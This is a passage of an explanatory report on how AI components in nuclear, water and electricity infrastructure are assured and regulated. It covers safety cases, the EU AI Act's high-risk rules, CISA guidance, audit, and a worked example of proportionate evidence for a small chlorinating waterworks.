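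Adelard proposes that companies introduce AI in order of difficulty, starting with systems that pose minimal safety risk, such as software that predicts maintenance needs or groups alarms for staff. For these, the company must show that a failure could not interfere with a safety function. Companies would then move to systems that affect safety but that conventional devices can keep within safe bounds, such as a controller with hard limits on its output.

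The next systems are those that conventional devices cannot fully monitor, where the plant has a safe state to fall back on. A simpler model, such as a decision tree, might check a neural network's decisions and block the dangerous ones. The last group is components whose failure could seriously damage a safety function. A company could justify one only by showing that it removes more risk than it adds and that using it is ALARP. The restrictions needed to make it safe might remove its advantage over conventional equipment.

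Adelard's route map, which it first drew up in 2021, divides the research into three overlapping phases. It allows one to two years to identify the main gaps, and one to five to deal with the problems of the first systems, which would have undemanding safety roles. It allows three to ten years to develop a mature approach that could justify AI in control rooms and the use of general-purpose tools. In March 2026, Adelard judged that the industry was still in the early stages of the first phase.

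That is slow progress, though Adelard says the pace depends on industry demand for AI as well as on research. It lists slow regulatory change, poor standards and a shortage of experts among the things that could block progress. It also warns that the risks may make AI infeasible in some safety-critical applications. The sandbox findings do not contradict this, because they concern narrow tasks with other protection around them. ONR sees signs that suitable system designs may make it possible to show adequate safety in some uses.

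### AI that drafts safety and licensing documents

Companies can use AI for paperwork long before they use it in the plant itself. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), a case study from Idaho National Laboratory (INL), examines generative AI for writing nuclear safety documents. The traditional process is slow and connects the work of different engineering disciplines poorly. The hope is that software will help keep the documents consistent with the design as it changes. If a cooling pipe were changed, for instance, engineers could find every safety claim that relies on it.

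The US Department of Energy has also completed a demonstration in which a tool from the company Everstar generated one chapter of an NRC licence application, according to Nuclear News. To show that the chapter is good enough, someone would still have to compare its errors with those in a chapter written by engineers.

Regulators use similar tools. Nakanishi, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, describes a generative AI system that helps NRC staff review requests to run reactors at higher power. The system works from selected documents and prewritten prompts to make its answers more reliable and easier to trace. The NRC intends it to support professional judgement, not replace it. ONR has also tried language models in its own work.

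Adelard places chat systems that help write safety documents in its lowest-risk group, provided that people check the results. But if a company drafts its safety case with one language model and the regulator reviews it with a similar one, both models may miss the same hazard, which would make the review less independent than it looked. A regulator could reduce this risk by having its specialists list the hazards they expect before they use the AI.

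### Where audit fits

Nuclear regulators rely on audit mainly to check that a company has done what its safety documents require. The last of the 18 criteria in the NRC's long-standing quality rules for reactors requires planned, periodic audits by people without direct responsibility for the work being audited. A British nuclear licence requires the company to have quality management arrangements, and ONR's inspectors check whether companies comply with their licences. For AI, ONR expects a mix of self-assessment, independent oversight inside the company, external assessment and peer review.

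An auditor can check much of what an AI safety case depends on, such as where the training data came from, who approved a retraining and whether a supplier has changed the software. Participants in the Nuclear Energy Agency's exercise wanted companies to keep data traceable and have it independently verified. If a company could not show where its images of weld defects came from, a good test score on them would be much weaker evidence.

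Adelard's management system is certified to ISO 9001, the general quality standard. Like certification to ISO/IEC 42001, this supports only a limited conclusion, and it gives ONR no reason to think that Adelard's judgements about AI are correct.

Whoever decides whether a 90% detection rate is acceptable for a particular weld needs to know what would happen if that weld leaked. An inspector with no training in AI could still find out that the company had installed a newer model than the one covered by its safety case, and that the evidence in the safety case might no longer apply.

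## Water and electricity: what is required without a licensing safety case

A nuclear regulator can examine every safety case because it oversees few plants. The United States has 94 power reactors, but about 3,000 electricity utilities and about 50,000 community water systems, more than four-fifths of which serve 3,300 people or fewer. No regulator could examine a full safety case for each utility and water system, and water and power companies generally don't need one to operate. They do have other duties, some of which limit the harm an AI component can do, though they were not written with AI in mind.

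### Existing duties in the water industry

The water industry's closest equivalent to a safety case is the water safety plan, which the World Health Organization has recommended since 2004. A company follows its water from the river to the tap and lists what could contaminate it at each step. For each hazard it chooses a control, sets a limit, and decides what staff must do when a reading crosses that limit. EU law now requires risk assessments of this kind, and companies must finish the first ones for their supply systems by January 2029. Governments may exempt suppliers that serve between 50 and 500 people.

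At the hypothetical water works, the AI component would appear in the plan as part of the chlorination control. The plan would include a hazard analysis and a list of safeguards, which make up roughly half of a safety case. It would not have to include an argument that the safeguards are sufficient, or evidence of how the company trained and tested the model.

American rules for river and lake water concentrate on the result. A works must remove or kill 99.9% of *Giardia*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, and 99.99% of viruses. To check the chlorine's share of this work, staff calculate

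CT = C × T

where C is the chlorine concentration left at the end of the contact time, in milligrams per litre, and T is the contact time in minutes. They compare the result with a table that allows for the water's temperature and acidity. A works with good filters might need a CT of about 9 at 20°C but about 23 at 5°C.

In the earlier example of a physics check, a storm left 0.25 milligrams of chlorine per litre after 60 minutes, which gives a CT of 15. That would be enough in summer but too little in winter. It is also above the separate US minimum of 0.2 for water leaving the works, so staff who checked only that minimum would see nothing wrong. Doing the full calculation prevents the mistake in the hypothetical safety case, which treated one chlorine reading as safe all year.

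These limits apply whether a person, a timer or an AI component chose the dose, but they do not require the company to produce evidence about the AI before installing it. Staff might learn from the day's calculation that the works had already supplied poorly disinfected water.

Cybersecurity duties apply to AI components only indirectly, and often exclude small companies. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their control computers, and to write an emergency plan. They must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done both, but do not send it the assessment. In 2023 the agency told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of waterworks, then withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations challenged it in court. Britain's 2018 cybersecurity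 regulations set the threshold for drinking water suppliers at 200,000 people.

### Existing duties in the power industry

Power grids have stricter common rules because a fault in one company's network can black out its neighbours. In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes mandatory standards, which a federal regulator approves. They cover the high-voltage grid and large power stations, but not most local distribution networks.

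Under these standards, control-room staff must run the grid so that losing any one line or generator would not start a chain of failures, even if an AI component recommended the arrangement. The cybersecurity standards also require companies to record the software on their most important control systems and authorise changes to it. A company that retrained a forecasting model in its control room might therefore have to log the new version, but it would not have to show that the new forecasts were as good as the old ones.

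Regional bodies audit the largest grid operators against the standards about every three years. The power industry therefore already has much of what supporters of audit want, including mandatory criteria, outside examiners and penalties, but it has no criterion for how reliable a trained model must be.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI in water and electricity as "high-risk". It places most of the duties on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A water company that trains its own dosing model is therefore both provider and user.

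Under the EU AI Act, AI is high-risk if a company intends to use it as a safety component in running the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. AI used only for non-safety purposes, such as improving efficiency, does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

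The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months before the amendment, are narrower. They limit the high-risk class to AI that directly protects the "physical integrity" of the infrastructure, and to companies that a national government has designated as critical. They also tell companies to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

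| Use of AI | High-risk in the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing pressure in a drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Finding anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It monitors critical functions |
| Predicting maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems work independently |
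| Patrolling a heating plant with a robot that only detects problems | No | The robot cannot intervene |
| Forecasting electricity demand | No | Other equipment handles safety |

Some of these distinctions are hard to follow. In its electricity examples, the European Commission accepts that a faulty forecast of grid imbalances could affect the grid's stability, but it does not class the forecasting model as high-risk because the link to harm is indirect. A system that warns the control room of a coming outage is also not classed as high-risk, partly because staff decide what to do. Yet the draft's general rule is that human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the high-risk list.

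The chlorine model might not meet the "physical integrity" test in the draft guidelines, because a wrong dose can make a town ill without damaging any pipes. Under the amended Act, the model should count as a safety component if its failure would endanger health. The Act takes precedence over the guidelines, but a company that read only the draft could misclassify the model.

Under the backup test, the company could argue that a wrong dose would never reach the public, because the works has a limiter, an analyser and an intake switch. But before the company added the switch, a winter storm could have defeated both other devices. The company therefore needs a sound hazard analysis, which is part of a safety case, to show that its backups are good enough to take the model out of the high-risk class and that it does not need the Act's documents.

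The condition about critical companies matters most for small utilities. Governments choose these companies partly by how many people depend on them, so most village waterworks will probably fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, points out that whether an AI system is in scope can depend on who uses it. Suppliers may not know which of their customers the government has designated, because the designation can be confidential. The Commission suggests that a designated company can require compliance in its purchase contract.

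### What the provider must produce, and who checks it

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life and show that its data are suitable. The provider must also write technical documentation, design the system so that people can supervise it, and make it keep logs automatically. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and under what conditions it may perform badly. Before release, the provider must set measures and probability thresholds and then test the system against them.

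This is recognisably engineering evidence, but the Act does not set the thresholds. One water company could set its limit at one wrong dose in 100 and another at one in 10,000, and each could document its choice. European technical standards are meant to supply more detail. Their late arrival was one reason Parliament and the Council gave for postponing the duties.

A provider of AI for water or electricity supply assesses its own compliance by checking its documents and management system. It signs a declaration that the AI system complies and registers the system with national authorities rather than in the EU's public database. Within the list of high-risk uses that includes infrastructure, the European Parliament and Council provide for outside assessors only for biometric systems, such as facial recognition. A different procedure can apply if the AI is part of a product already covered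 by its own EU safety law.

The Act therefore requires many of the contents of a safety case but not the independent examination that supporters of audit consider essential. Authorities can ask for the documents and act on violations, but no one outside the company has to read them before the AI goes into use. According to Shumaker's *EU AI Act*, another law firm's summary, national authorities rather than the EU's AI Office will supervise AI in critical infrastructure, even where one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it.

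If a utility turned an ordinary AI tool into a safety component, the utility would become its provider, and the original developer would have to hand over documents, disclose known ways the tool can fail, and give enough access for testing. But a developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its tool into a high-risk system. Many developers of general-purpose language models may do this, and a utility should treat it as a warning about the product.

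The duties for infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products with their own safety laws to 2 August 2028. The Act already applies in part and, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), is expected to take full effect in 2028.

Systems already in use by December 2027 are generally exempt until someone makes a significant change to their design. The exemption covers a system's type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. McCann FitzGerald notes that systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may matter for towns that run their own waterworks.

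The exemption depends on whether retraining a model counts as changing its design. If it does, a company that retrains every three months would soon lose it. If it doesn't, the company could replace everything the model had learned and still keep the exemption based on a version from 2027. Safety engineers would treat the retrained model as a new component.

### American guidance on operational technology

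The United States has no equivalent law. For AI in these plants, it relies mainly on existing sector rules and voluntary guidance. The fullest guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA wrote the guidance with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

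The agencies first tell companies to ask whether they need AI or whether an established technology would do. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, because such models can produce plausible but false information. They also advise against letting AI control equipment without a person involved, because problems can grow before staff notice them.

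Much of the remaining advice is about the equipment and people around the AI:

- The company should define safe operating limits and return to a conventional system when the AI's performance falls below a set level.
- Staff should practise running the plant by hand and learn to check the AI against other sensors, or even their own senses.
- Engineers should test the AI away from the working plant first, then on realistic equipment, and only then in service.
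- Where possible, the plant should send data out to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in.
- The contract should let the company switch off AI features, and the supplier should report any sign that the AI can give bad advice.

CISA and its partners therefore agree most with the engineers who would make the surrounding system safe. They also recommend regular audits. But they acknowledge that auditors may struggle to trace an AI decision, and that most international AI standards suit office computing better than control systems. For wider risk management, they refer companies to a NIST framework, which is also voluntary.

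A worked example in the guidance shows why a list of good practices cannot replace a hazard analysis. A fictional company wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead and hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk listed in the example is that the company might replace equipment too early. A hazard analyst would also ask what happens if the AI misses a failing generator, especially if the company has stopped its fixed-interval inspections.

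The guidance is voluntary. A day after it was published, WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, circulated it in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), with a warning that attackers increasingly target control systems. But circulating the guidance does not give a utility the staff to act on its 25 pages of advice.

### Is a checklist a reasonable standard of care?

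If an AI component or a cyberattack makes a town's water unsafe, a court may ask whether the utility took reasonable care. Jablonski, Wells and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the IT Checklist* that US policy applies the wrong standard. In practice, they write, a company shows reasonable care by documenting its security controls and reporting incidents, neither of which proves that its plant would stay safe when the controls fail. Their paper covers digital control systems in general, not AI in particular.

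The researchers collected 292 US policy documents from 2000 to 2025 and classified what each required. They then sorted the requirements by four phases of an incident. For systems that control physical equipment, they counted 125 requirements:

| Phase | Requirements | What they mostly consist of |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate an attack or failure | 68 | Plans, processes and paperwork |
| Withstand it | 46 | References to outside standards, most of them written for office computing |
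| Recover from it | 8 | Reporting and coordination (7 of the 8) |
| Adapt afterwards | 3 | Engineering changes (2 of the 3, for railways and dams) |

The 46 requirements in the second row matter most for safety. Of these, 40 refer companies to another standard: 28 to general information-security rules on matters such as passwords and record-keeping, and only 12 to standards for industrial or similar equipment, which connect a control to the physical harm it should prevent.

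Following the wrong standard can add a hazard. A rule that locks an account after three failed passwords protects an office computer, but at a waterworks it could lock out an employee who mistypes a password while trying to stop the chlorine pumps. Jablonski and colleagues cite a lockout feature that kept staff out of building controls, and encryption that delayed signals beyond the tenth of a second that some safety controls allow.

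Under one proposal, a company should be able to trace each digital control to a specific physical hazard. It should also write a structured assurance case showing that the plant can reach a safe state without its digital systems, and install fallbacks that do not depend on software, such as mechanical interlocks. The federal government would subsidise this equipment, since a company that pays for it gains no advantage over one that does not. The proposal combines a safety case with the principle of making the surrounding system safe.

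The study counted requirements but did not check whether companies covered by engineering rules had fewer accidents, so it is better evidence of what the rules contain than of their effects. The researchers built their collection from a chart of defence policies, so military documents are over-represented, and they classified every document themselves. Some utilities may also do more than the rules require.

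A 2025 industry survey of US defence contractors is relevant to the EU's reliance on self-assessment. In the survey, 69% said they complied with a federal security standard, but only 30% had passed a verified assessment. Some contractors may have complied but not yet been assessed, so the gap does not measure false claims. It still suggests that regulators should not take a company's own declaration as proof.

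Jablonski and colleagues are also wary of flexible rules. A 2021 security directive for railways required companies to divide their networks so that an attack on one part could not spread. A replacement proposed in 2024 would let them meet broader goals through a risk-management programme, which the researchers consider a step backwards. British nuclear regulation suggests that flexible goals can still be demanding if a company has to justify how it meets them and a competent regulator reads the justification. A regulator that has few inspectors for thousands of utilities may do better with a fixed rule that anyone can check.

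### Buying assurance and building resilience

techUK's paper of November 2026 relies less on new engineering rules and more on the market. Because infrastructure companies buy most of their AI, Buckley writes, the purchase is a natural point at which to check it. The paper would recognise procurement staff as people who make decisions about AI governance, and would train them for it. It also wants insurance, incident reporting and legal liability to give companies reasons to seek good evidence, supported by a profession with recognised skills and certificates.

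This is closest to the audit approach, although techUK wants continued monitoring after the purchase instead of a single assessment. techUK asks government and sector regulators to develop criteria for when AI-supported decisions need extra safeguards, and to add AI to existing incident-reporting schemes instead of creating new ones. It does not regard the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as the right law for governing AI.

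Existing regulators know the plants, and the Drinking Water Inspectorate, for example, knows what can go wrong with chlorination. But buyers can check only what they know to ask about. A procurement officer might compare two suppliers' certificates and never ask whether either supplier had tested its model on cold, cloudy water. techUK represents technology companies, many of which would prefer purchase terms to binding rules, so its confidence in procurement deserves some caution.

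In their December 2026 study for Carnegie, Pendleton and colleagues assume that AI will become part of the infrastructure itself. They point out that power and water companies increasingly need AI, while AI needs electricity, cooling water and telecommunications. Their earlier work examined a similar risk in cloud computing, where a few very large companies hold the systems that many others rely on.

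A single fault could therefore remove several safeguards at once. If the chlorine model ran in a distant data centre, a storm that clouded the river might also cut the plant's internet connection. Hundreds of utilities using the same service could lose it in the same hour, just when their staff were busiest. An audit of one company would probably not reveal these shared risks, and neither would a safety case for one plant unless it also covered systems outside the plant.

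Pendleton and colleagues favour resilience, meaning that essential services keep running or recover quickly when a part fails. Like CISA, they emphasise the surrounding system more than proof that the AI is reliable. They want companies and governments to act while investment in AI is high, because that money could also pay for stronger safeguards.

### What a small waterworks could produce

To use invented figures, suppose the works serves 4,000 people and a full safety case costs £100,000. That is £25 per resident. At the same price, a safety case for a city of a million would cost 10p per resident. The ALARP test allows for some of this difference, because a safeguard that protects fewer people prevents less harm. But serving fewer people does not lower each resident's own risk from badly treated water.

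Small utilities can have severe accidents. In May 2000, heavy rain washed cattle manure into a shallow well that supplied Walkerton, a Canadian town of about 5,000 people. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. For years, the staff had added too little chlorine and recorded false readings. The public inquiry concluded that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors, which are fairly simple devices, would have prevented the outbreak. No AI was involved, but the accident shows that a small utility's records may be a poor guide to the state of its water.

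A proportionate approach would therefore start with the equipment and add only as much documentation as the company needs to justify relying on it.

| Evidence | Who could realistically produce it |
|---|---|
| A reason for using AI instead of a conventional controller | The works' own staff, in a page or two |
| A list of AI hazards, added to the water safety plan | Staff, with a water chemist shared by several utilities |
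| Hard dose limits and an automatic shut-off, with monthly test records | An equipment installer, then staff |
| A year in which the model only advised | Staff, who compare its doses with their own each day |
| Regular practice at setting the dose by hand | Staff |
| Records of training data, tests and known failures | The supplier, or a shared engineer if the utility trained the model |
| Statistical proof that the model fails less than once in 10,000 demands | Nobody at this scale |

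The automatic shut-off matters more here than at a large works. The company has three employees and may have nobody on site at night, so it cannot rely on someone reaching the controls within 20 minutes of an alarm. The shut-off needs to respond to cold and cloudy water as well as to low chlorine, for the same reasons the larger company installed its intake switch. The works also needs enough stored water to last until someone arrives.

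Small utilities could share much of the remaining work. If 30 of them used the same frozen model on similar rivers, a year of daily comparisons would provide nearly 11,000 tests. If none of those tests produced a wrong dose, they would support a claim of fewer than one failure in about 3,600 ordinary demands. Two storms at each works would add 60 storm tests, which, if independent, would support a claim of fewer than one failure in about 20 storm demands. But one weather system could produce storms at all 30 works on the same day, so the evidence about storms would be much weaker.

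EU law lets small and medium-sized providers use a simplified form for their technical documents. They must also match their quality management to their size without lowering the level of protection. The form may help small AI suppliers more than small utilities. The EU's general definition of small and medium-sized companies normally excludes those that public bodies control, so a town-owned waterworks that trained its own model might not qualify.

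Independent checks can also be inexpensive. At least every three years, state inspectors in the United States already visit most community waterworks that use river or lake water. An inspector could feed the chlorine analyser a sample with too little chlorine and see whether the works shuts itself down, then ask an employee to set the dose by hand. The shut-off test would take perhaps an hour and require no knowledge of machine learning. If the shut-off fails or the employee cannot set the dose, the utility should not let an AI component control it. A conventional controller that adjusts chlorine to the flow would probably serve the town better.
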